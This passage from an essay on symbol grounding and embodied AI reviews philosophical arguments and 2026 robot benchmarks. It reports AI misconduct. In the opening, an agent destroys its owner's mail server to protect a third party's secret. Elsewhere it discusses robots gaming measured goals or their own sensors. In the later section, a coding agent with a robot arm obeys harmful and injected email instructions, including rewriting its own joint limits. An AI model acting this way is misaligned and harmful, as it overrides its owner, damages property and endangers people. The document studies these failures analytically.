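*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a software agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, and it didn't realise that its owner would lose access to the server too. The paper compares this to the frame problem, a classic difficulty in AI of representing everything that an action changes and everything it leaves alone. The agent had no body and wasn't tampering with a reward, so the case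 is only indirect evidence about robots. But it does show an agent damaging part of its own connection to the world because it didn't understand what depended on that part.

For many robots, a fixed boundary between agent and environment is a good approximation. An arm bolted to a counter can't reach its own memory, and engineers can protect its camera and store its records on another computer. Demski and Garrabrant also defend abstract theories in general, because a model that nobody could run may still explain something about working systems. They add that an embedded agent has to solve problems different in kind from the ones these theories address. That claim is convincing for agents that can rewrite their own software, but much less so for the bolted arm.

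### Are objects simply there?

All the examples so far take mugs, trays and corridor cells for granted. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought this was a mistake. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his claim that dividing the world into objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs".

Smith compared the world to a group of islands, according to drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). The number of islands depends on how much detail we include, since someone has to decide whether each outcrop of rock counts. Similarly, if a mug in a kitchen breaks into three pieces, its symbol `mug-1` could refer to the largest piece, to all three or to nothing, and the camera image doesn't determine which.

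Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, discusses what Smith calls an inscription error, in which a designer builds assumptions about the world into a system and then treats them as a discovery. Toribio's example is AM, an early mathematics program that seemed remarkably successful until its programmer conceded that much of the mathematical knowledge was implicit in the programming language. Robotics researchers risk the same error if they test a system on images in which people have already outlined every mug. A high score on that test wouldn't show that the system can work out what the objects are.

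Smith uses "registration" to mean taking part of the world to be an object. He illustrates its beginnings with an imaginary super-sunflower. An ordinary sunflower follows the sun only while sunlight reaches it, but the super-sunflower keeps turning when the sun disappears, so it faces the right way when the sun returns. While the sun is hidden, nothing forces the flower to match its position, so the flower can be wrong about where the sun is. Smith holds that a system can be about something only when it can keep track of that thing while cut off from it.

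An anchoring system that remembers a gas bottle behind a pillar does something similar, but Smith asks for more. Suppose someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, and someone else swaps the stick just before copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. In Smith's view, the computer can't distinguish a particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

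One reply is that a computer could check the stick's serial number. A robot with a probabilistic anchoring system could also give separate probabilities to "someone moved the mug" and "someone replaced it", so it can represent the difference even when it can't see one. Smith also requires that the difference *matter* to the system, and Mitchell agrees with him that nothing is at stake for today's chatbots. Caring about the difference may be a condition for genuine understanding, but it has little to do with the immediate danger. If the robot serves a guest the mug containing someone else's medicine, the guest is at risk whether or not the robot cares.

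Toribio objects that Smith doesn't meet his own standard. Smith wants a theory that doesn't assume a division between subject and object, yet he begins with the same division under other names, an "s-region" and an "o-region" of the world that later become subject and object. Toribio also doubts that Smith's account can provide objects stable enough for logical reasoning. If Smith can't avoid starting assumptions, we can hardly expect engineers to. But Smith also makes a more modest demand that engineers could meet, which is that theorists state where they got each assumption and what they gave up by making it.

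### Software and whatever runs it

Smith's last book makes a related complaint about computer science. According to Booktopia's description of *Computational Reflections* (2026), he argues that the field's standard theory explains mechanism but almost completely ignores meaning. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, directs a different criticism at theories of intelligent software. Let *f*₁ be a program, *f*₂ the hardware or other interpreter that runs it, and *f*₃ the world in which it acts. What actually happens is

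*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)),

so nobody can say how well *f*₁ will perform without knowing *f*₂. Suppose program A sends a 1 to close the gripper and a 0 to open it, while program B does the reverse. On one arm, A picks up mugs and B drops them. If an engineer swaps two wires, B becomes the better program.

Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that favours simple hypotheses about its environment. It measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of its program on some reference computer. If the agent only makes predictions, changing the reference computer changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. But Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of computer matters when the agent also acts, and that this undermines existing claims that AIXI is optimal. Bennett calls the underlying mistake "computational dualism", because it treats software as a mind separate from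 its body, as Descartes treated the soul.

Bennett instead describes the agent and its surroundings as parts of one system, using a finite vocabulary of possible facts. An agent learns best if it chooses the "weakest" policy that fits its examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. It would reach the upper limit of intelligence by choosing the weakest correct policy in the best possible vocabulary. No physical system can reach this limit, because its vocabulary can't be unlimited. Bennett takes this to suggest that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have assumed.

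This conclusion doesn't follow. We can infer little from an unreachable limit about how much harm a system could do below it, and the calculation also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. The premise is better, and it suggests another risk. If behaviour depends on *f*₂, a program that passes a safety test on one robot arm may be unsafe on another. Testing complete robots may not catch this, because developers also release vision-language-action models for other people to use on their own arms.

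Rejecting dualism doesn't require accepting Bennett's theory, either. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) also finds a "shadow" of dualism in research on intelligence, but attributes it to the idea that the body's contribution is distinct from the brain's. It treats both as computation. On that view, the arm's wiring is another part of the program, and a fair test has to include it.

### Armstrong's practical definition

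Most of these arguments concern what a symbol really refers to. In *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, Stuart Armstrong prefers a question that an observer can answer by experiment. He defines an agent's symbol as grounded if it is reliable enough, across a wide variety of environments, for someone else to use it as evidence about its referent.

Suppose a robot's symbol `hot` switches on when its camera sees steam above a mug. In a cool kitchen, this is good evidence that the coffee is hot. But a travel cup with a lid gives off no visible steam, so `hot` stays off even when the coffee is scalding. A second robot looks for steam too, but it also remembers when someone poured the coffee, and touches the cup if in doubt. Its symbol is good evidence in both cases, because the robot can correct for interference with one of its sources.

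The definition doesn't require the world to contain a precise category. Armstrong notes that "human being" would be very hard to define in terms of physics, but two agents can understand each other if each knows roughly what the other means. An observer can therefore ask what a symbol is grounded *as*, and in which contexts, but the answer depends on the observer's own model. If an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold, an observer can treat the combination as a symbol for cold, even though the agent has no such symbol. The definition measures how useful an agent's states are to other people, not whether the symbols mean anything to the agent, which was what Harnad and Smith wanted to explain.

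Whether a symbol counts as grounded depends partly on which environments are considered. Observers normally choose these, but a capable agent also creates new ones by acting. A `mug_on_tray` symbol could be excellent evidence that a mug is on the tray in a thousand kitchens, yet stop being evidence once a planner looks for the easiest way to make the symbol read true. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this effect as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. A good test of grounding should therefore give the robot the goal of making the symbol read true, and then check the tray independently.

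In 2020, Armstrong also suspected that the GPT series of language models would stay near human level because their symbols were ungrounded and nothing in their training would push them to model physics. This forecast has not held up. Mitchell, who doubts that machines understand anything, credits AI with gold medals in mathematics competitions, and later systems have solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Either these systems' symbols are better grounded than Armstrong expected, or a system can become very capable without grounding. The second possibility would be worse, because poor grounding would then not limit the harm a system could cause.

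### The sceptics' case

Many engineers expect to solve the problem of reference piece by piece. Image classifiers learned to recognise dogs through better networks, faster computers and more data, without anyone first settling how the word "dog" refers to dogs. A self-driving car that takes people to the right address already has, for practical purposes, a goal about the world. On this view, each remaining difficulty will show up as a fault that makes a product less useful, and someone will fix it.

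After the Tempe collision, Uber did change its software to keep an object's history, which supports the engineers' view. But the fault was discovered because the collision killed a woman. The engineers' approach also depends on people noticing faults. When the robot hides a stain by turning it to the wall, the owner is satisfied, and a system with a reasoning shortcut gives the right answers as long as conditions stay the same.

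Another reply is that learned concepts may converge on human ones. "Mug" and "tree" pick out patterns that help any observer make predictions, so training should tend to produce these concepts whatever method developers use. Larger language and image networks correspond more closely to each other than smaller ones do, which fits this idea. If the trend continues, the pointers problem could shrink to finding the right variable in a network that already contains it. This reply would do the most to undermine the case for concern, but it is weakest for a concept's borderline cases. Two versions of "clean" can agree about nearly every mug in ordinary use, but a planner that looks for the easiest way to satisfy one of them will tend to find the cases where they differ.

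Sceptics can also point out that every science leaves things out. Astronomers can treat planets as points when they calculate orbits because a planet's size has very little effect on its orbit. Similarly, engineers can safely leave a robot's camera mount out of their model if the mount never moves. But they can't rely on this if the robot can move the mount, especially if moving it would raise the robot's score.

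### What the arguments predict

These replies weaken the pointers problem least, because it requires neither a brilliant planner nor a robot that rewrites its own software. Apart from simple accidents, the delusion box and embedded agency matter mainly for agents that can predict how their actions will affect their own sensors. De Blanc's argument holds for changes to everyday categories, but probably not for changes in physics. Smith's argument is more useful as a warning about how researchers test their systems than as an account of danger. Bennett is right that a program's performance depends on what runs it, but this doesn't make advanced AI safe.

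Each argument implies something that researchers could look for in robots.

| Argument | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Delusion box | Robots that plan to raise a score from their own sensors will interfere with the sensors when this costs less than doing the task |
| Pointers problem | As robots get better at achieving a measured goal, measured success will increasingly overstate what their owners got |
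| Ontology change | Errors will cluster after updates to a robot's categories, especially for goals its sensors can't check |
| Embedded agency | Robots will disturb their own sensors and records by accident, in ways their models leave out |
| Smith on objects | Performance will fall when it is unclear what counts as one object |
| Bennett on software | The better of two control programs on one robot will sometimes be the worse one on another |

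Some results would weaken the case for concern. If robots that plan well interfere with their sensors no more often than robots that only imitate people, the delusion box may have little relevance to agents that anyone can build. And if the gap between measured success and what owners wanted shrinks as models improve, even when the robots optimise hard, the sceptics are probably right that learned concepts are converging on human ones.

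## Do today's robots fail in the ways these arguments predict?

Until recently, most robots were too clumsy for these predictions to matter much. For example, a robot that can't reliably lift a mug is unlikely to hold a photograph of a mug in front of its camera. As of late 2026, the best systems can handle many ordinary objects, and researchers have tested what happens when the camera, the instruction or the scene changes.

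### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains how it worked. Google started with a language model that could also process images, and trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations in which people steered robots by remote control. The robot's software sent the model a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. RT-2 output a short string of numbers for the gripper's target position (for example *x* = 128, *y* = 91, *z* = 241), its rotation and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times.

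The robot demonstrations contained nothing about Taylor Swift, but the arm still moved the can to a photo of her. The link between the name and the face must have come from earlier training on internet data, and the demonstrations only had to connect it to movement.

Some newer robots run on general-purpose models that nobody trained for a particular robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which looks at camera images, writes commands for the gripper and checks the results. In simulation, after studying demonstrations and writing notes, the model completed 37% of a set of long household activities, compared with 15% for the best earlier system. The team also tried it on eight real robots without demonstrations.

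| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way and searching (one robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

The model is slow. On a humanoid robot, deliberation used about 90% of each run's time, and a single manipulation trial took over an hour.

Some trials ended because the robot overloaded its own body. GPT-6 Astra had no direct signal of how much force its commands put on the joints. The fingers of one hand stalled under load and heated to 62 °C, and both of another robot's attempts to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated. These failures were unrelated to reference, but the embedded agency argument predicts accidents of this kind, since the robot's motors are part of the world it acts on and the model had too little information about them.

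### The same task from a different angle

Researchers often compare vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models score above 90%. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for differences in object positions too small to see.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models, changing one thing at a time. They moved the camera, gave the arm a different starting pose, reworded the instruction, and moved the target object or added others. Three papers from 2026 report results on the same test for newer models: *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* for w²VLA, *RoboSeed* for ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* for a model that also predicts how the scene will change. The table gives success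 rates in percent for three of the older models and these three newer ones.

| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| w²VLA (2026) | 88.6 | 9.8 | – | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | – |
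| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | – |

Some of the camera changes were turns of 2 to 10 degrees, though even one degree can make a gripper miss a mug's handle. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot, because the researchers moved only the outside camera. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 60% of these trials, while a version without one succeeded in 17%.

Training on more varied scenes also helped, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a new starting pose. ΔWAM, by contrast, succeeds more often with new starting poses (96%) than with moved cameras (61%).

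These tests record only whether the robot succeeded, so they can't show whether it failed to find the object, misjudged where it was, or couldn't steer the arm there. Most of the stronger models coped well with new backgrounds, but a robot could do that either by recognising the target or by reaching for a memorised spot. Fei and colleagues found evidence of memorisation, since several models did almost as well when extra objects appeared but much worse when the target moved. *RoboSeed* adds that some changes are harder than others, so a lower score doesn't establish a cause.

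The results also support only part of the embedded agency argument. They show how much a displaced camera can reduce a robot's performance, but the researchers moved the camera themselves, and nobody counted how often robots knock their own cameras out of position.

GPT-6 Astra can partly make up for a bad view by trying again. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the model still had some success when researchers mirrored its camera images, removed some camera views, or randomly shifted each movement by about 10 centimetres. The test was small, and its results don't separate adaptation from repeated attempts. In one episode with a single wrist camera, the model failed within the standard limit and succeeded only in a longer rerun.

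### A changed instruction, the same movement

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm to most of these models. Fei and colleagues suspected that some models weren't using the instruction at all, so they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank one. On a set of tasks about picking up different objects, it did about as well as before. It did much worse only on longer tasks. They then kept the scene the same and changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

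Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a random string of letters, the robot made nearly the same movement.

A robot that fetches the soup whatever it is told fails the causal test in Quigley and Maynard's audit, because it succeeds just as often without the instruction. Its earlier successes weren't evidence that its word "soup" was grounded. The failure resembles a reasoning shortcut. Each training scene came with only one task, so the robot could always get the task right by acting on the scene and ignoring the words.

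Something inside the network may still refer to soup. In the study of π0.5 discussed earlier, networks encoded information about the instruction but often didn't act on it. A robot could therefore have an inner state that correctly represents tomato sauce but has no influence on its arm. Whether or not it has such a state, the one that does guide the arm seems to stand for something like "the usual place", at least on a theory such as Shea's.

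Changing the order of the steps can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues cite results on a newer benchmark in which π0.5 completed 83% of tasks in their original order and none when the order changed. It didn't even complete the correct first step. In one reordered task, the robot had to put the moka pot on the stove before turning the stove on, instead of afterwards. These could be planning failures, but a robot that repeats the sequence it practised would get the same score.

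Some systems can do the changed tasks. The next table gives average success rates on LIBERO-PRO, which includes new tasks and scenes with moved objects. Both sets of GPT-6 Astra results came from systems that used notes from earlier practice.

| System | Different task (%) | Objects moved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort (Cai and colleagues) | 99.0 | 97.5 |

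This is a large improvement in a year. The notes that Cai and colleagues used contained no coordinates or stored movements, so GPT-6 Astra had to find the objects in each new scene. This made it slow, and attempts took about 13 to 28 minutes on average, depending on the type of task. The result is strong evidence that a robot can follow a changed instruction and locate a moved object. It doesn't show that vision-language-action models have overcome the problem, because GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm without one.

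### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing from the scene. The robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot grasped the can.

They call these errors hallucinations, but it is unclear what the robot got wrong. It may have had an inner state that represented a bottle as present, which would be misrepresentation. Or it may have had no state about the bottle, only a habit of moving to that spot in that kitchen. The movement is the same in both cases. A model that outputs only movements has no way to report that something is missing, except perhaps by keeping still.

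GPT-6 Astra describes what it sees, so its mistakes are easier to interpret. In one simulated task, it had to hang mugs on pegs. A mug's handle overlapped with a peg in its head camera image, and the model took this as evidence that the mug was hanging there. It didn't check that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. When it tried again, it treated its fingers closing as proof that it had touched the mug, but it hadn't.

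Here the word "mug" referred to the right object, but the image was ambiguous because a handle in front of a peg and a handle around it can look the same from one angle. The model treated one interpretation as certain, so this was mainly a failure to handle uncertainty. It was also partly a planning failure, since a second view or a gentle tug would have shown whether the handle was around the peg.

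GPT-6 Astra sometimes does look again when its view is blocked. In one task on a real two-armed robot, it had to put a flower in a vase, but the arm holding the flower blocked its own camera's view of the opening. The model moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, and then inserted the flower. The delusion box argument predicts the opposite behavior for a robot that is trying to get a high score from its sensors. But this one success is a weak test of the argument, because a better view helped with the task and the model had nothing to gain from a false image.

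Other AI systems can't yet reliably catch such errors. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which vision-language models judged whether robots had completed delicate assembly tasks. The best model scored 60% on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

### Choosing the right object and failing to move it

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers to trace where a failure starts and how it spreads. The layers are the hardware, the operating software, the algorithms that perceive and decide, and the cloud services that supply data and updates. The division helps show whether a crash began with a bad sensor or a bad update. But perception, planning and control all belong to the third layer, so the scheme doesn't distinguish between them.

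*LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from September 2026, comes closer. It gave seven general-purpose models ten simulated tasks in which the movements were deliberately simple and the hard part was identifying the target, such as an object between two others or the heaviest of three identical-looking mugs. Diao and colleagues scored whether a model chose the right target separately from whether it completed the task. They also set five harder tasks with an obvious target and a difficult movement, such as inserting a tube. A model got credit for a task only if it succeeded in all three attempts.

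| Model | Right target (%) | Completed the task (%) | Completed harder movements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Every model chose the right target in at least nine of the ten tasks, but most then failed to do what the task required. Reference is no longer the main obstacle for these models in scenes with clearly separate objects. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports a similar result on LIBERO-Plus, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 87% of trials that tested its understanding of the task and 58% of those that required precision.

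But some of the remaining failures that looked like poor control probably came from uncertainty about how far away things were. In a further test on ten tasks with clear targets, Diao and colleagues varied what three of the models could sense. With only colour images and the arm's position, GPT-6 Astra completed 30% of the tasks. Adding measurements of force and speed raised this to 50%, and adding depth raised it to 70%. Adding depth also raised the completion rate of each of the two Claude models by 20 percentage points.

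As control of movement improves, planning and memory become the bigger problem. On the hardest long tasks, 53% of GPT-6 Astra's failures at a stage came from an action in another stage, such as putting an object down in the way. Mistakes in the movement itself caused 24% of its failures, compared with 82% for Claude Opus 5.

### Hazards in the words and hazards in the scene

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, November 2026) tested what happens when a coding agent gets a robot arm. A coding agent is a language model that can run programs, read files and browse the web. Sun and Zhang wrote 36 test cases in which an instruction or something the agent read could lead to harm, and ran them in simulation with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

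They distinguish two kinds of hazard by the information an agent needs to recognise them. A hazard is visible in the instruction if the instruction and the agent's general knowledge are enough to conclude that the action is unsafe. It is visible only in the scene if the agent also needs what it observes to reach that conclusion. For example, someone asks the robot to turn on a switch, which is normally harmless, but this switch powers a soldering iron that is lying on a wooden desk.

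Going by the reported percentages, 17 cases involved a user who meant no harm, eight involved a malicious user, and 11 involved an instruction that an outsider had planted in something like an email. The table shows how often each kind of case ended in an unsafe state.

| Model | Well-meaning user (%) | Malicious user (%) | Planted instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 71 | 50 | 91 |
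| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 76 | 63 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 94 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82 | 71 | 82 |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. Whenever a case ended safely, the robot had tried to complete the task and failed, so the lower rates at low effort were due to poor execution rather than caution. Cai and colleagues cite a similar result from another study, in which GPT-6 Astra refused only two of 100 deliberately harmful requests and completed 60.

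The results don't specifically support reading the soldering-iron case as a grounding failure, in which the model understood the word "switch" but not the switch in front of it. Sun and Zhang don't give separate scores for the two kinds of hazard, and the models also obeyed when the harm was obvious from the words, as when a user asked for a prohibited slogan. Poor perception can't explain that, and a model that never refuses will turn on the soldering iron whether or not it has noticed the desk.

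A researcher could help separate the explanations by showing the model the same picture and asking what would happen if someone turned on the switch. The fault lies in its planning if it predicts a fire, and in its perception if it overlooks the iron.

Sun and Zhang also ran five cases once each on a real arm with GPT-6 Astra, and all five ended in harm. In one, the robot was told to wipe "the green object", a bare memory module, and used a wet tissue. It identified the object correctly, so this wasn't a failure of reference. A robot that asks for help only when it can't tell which object a person means wouldn't have asked here, because the instruction made that clear.

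Another real-arm case is harder to classify. In the main text, the robot had to carry a cup of water along a path over a memory module, but according to a caption, it was told to pour the liquid onto "the green circuit board". If the caption is right, the danger is clear from the instruction itself.

In one of the cases with a planted instruction, an email falsely claimed that a joint could turn by at most 40 degrees. The agent changed the limit in the robot's settings from 320 to 40, which reduced its own range of movement for every later task. A theory that takes the set of actions as given can't represent that change. Ordinary security measures, such as write-protecting the settings, could prevent it.

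### A kitchen that doesn't wait

Cai and colleagues built a simulated apartment, gave GPT-6 Astra control of a robot in it, and asked for things people might want, such as breakfast. Unlike most simulators, theirs keeps running while the model thinks. They describe a handful of failures, too few to estimate a failure rate.

While putting away groceries, the robot opened the refrigerator to store the milk, then began carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. The door was closed by the end of the episode, so a test that checks only the final state would have missed the problem. An existing benchmark for cooking bacon has a similar gap, because it counts burnt bacon as cooked and doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove.

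These gaps between what a test measures and what an owner wants fit the pointers problem. But the episodes can't show whether such gaps grow as robots improve, because they involve one model at one time. They also differ from the case of a robot that hides a stain, because nothing suggests that GPT-6 Astra was exploiting the test. It seems to have lost track of the door while it attended to the fruit, which is a failure of memory and planning.

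In another episode, the robot was frying an egg while GPT-6 Astra watched through the head camera. The model correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision itself took eight seconds, and the robot turned the burner off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred. The model had identified the right egg, judged its state correctly and chosen the right action, but the robot acted too late. Timing also mattered in the Tempe collision, where the car's software held back braking for a second. A faster model would reduce the delay, and so would a planner that allowed for its own processing time and turned the burner off before the egg was done.
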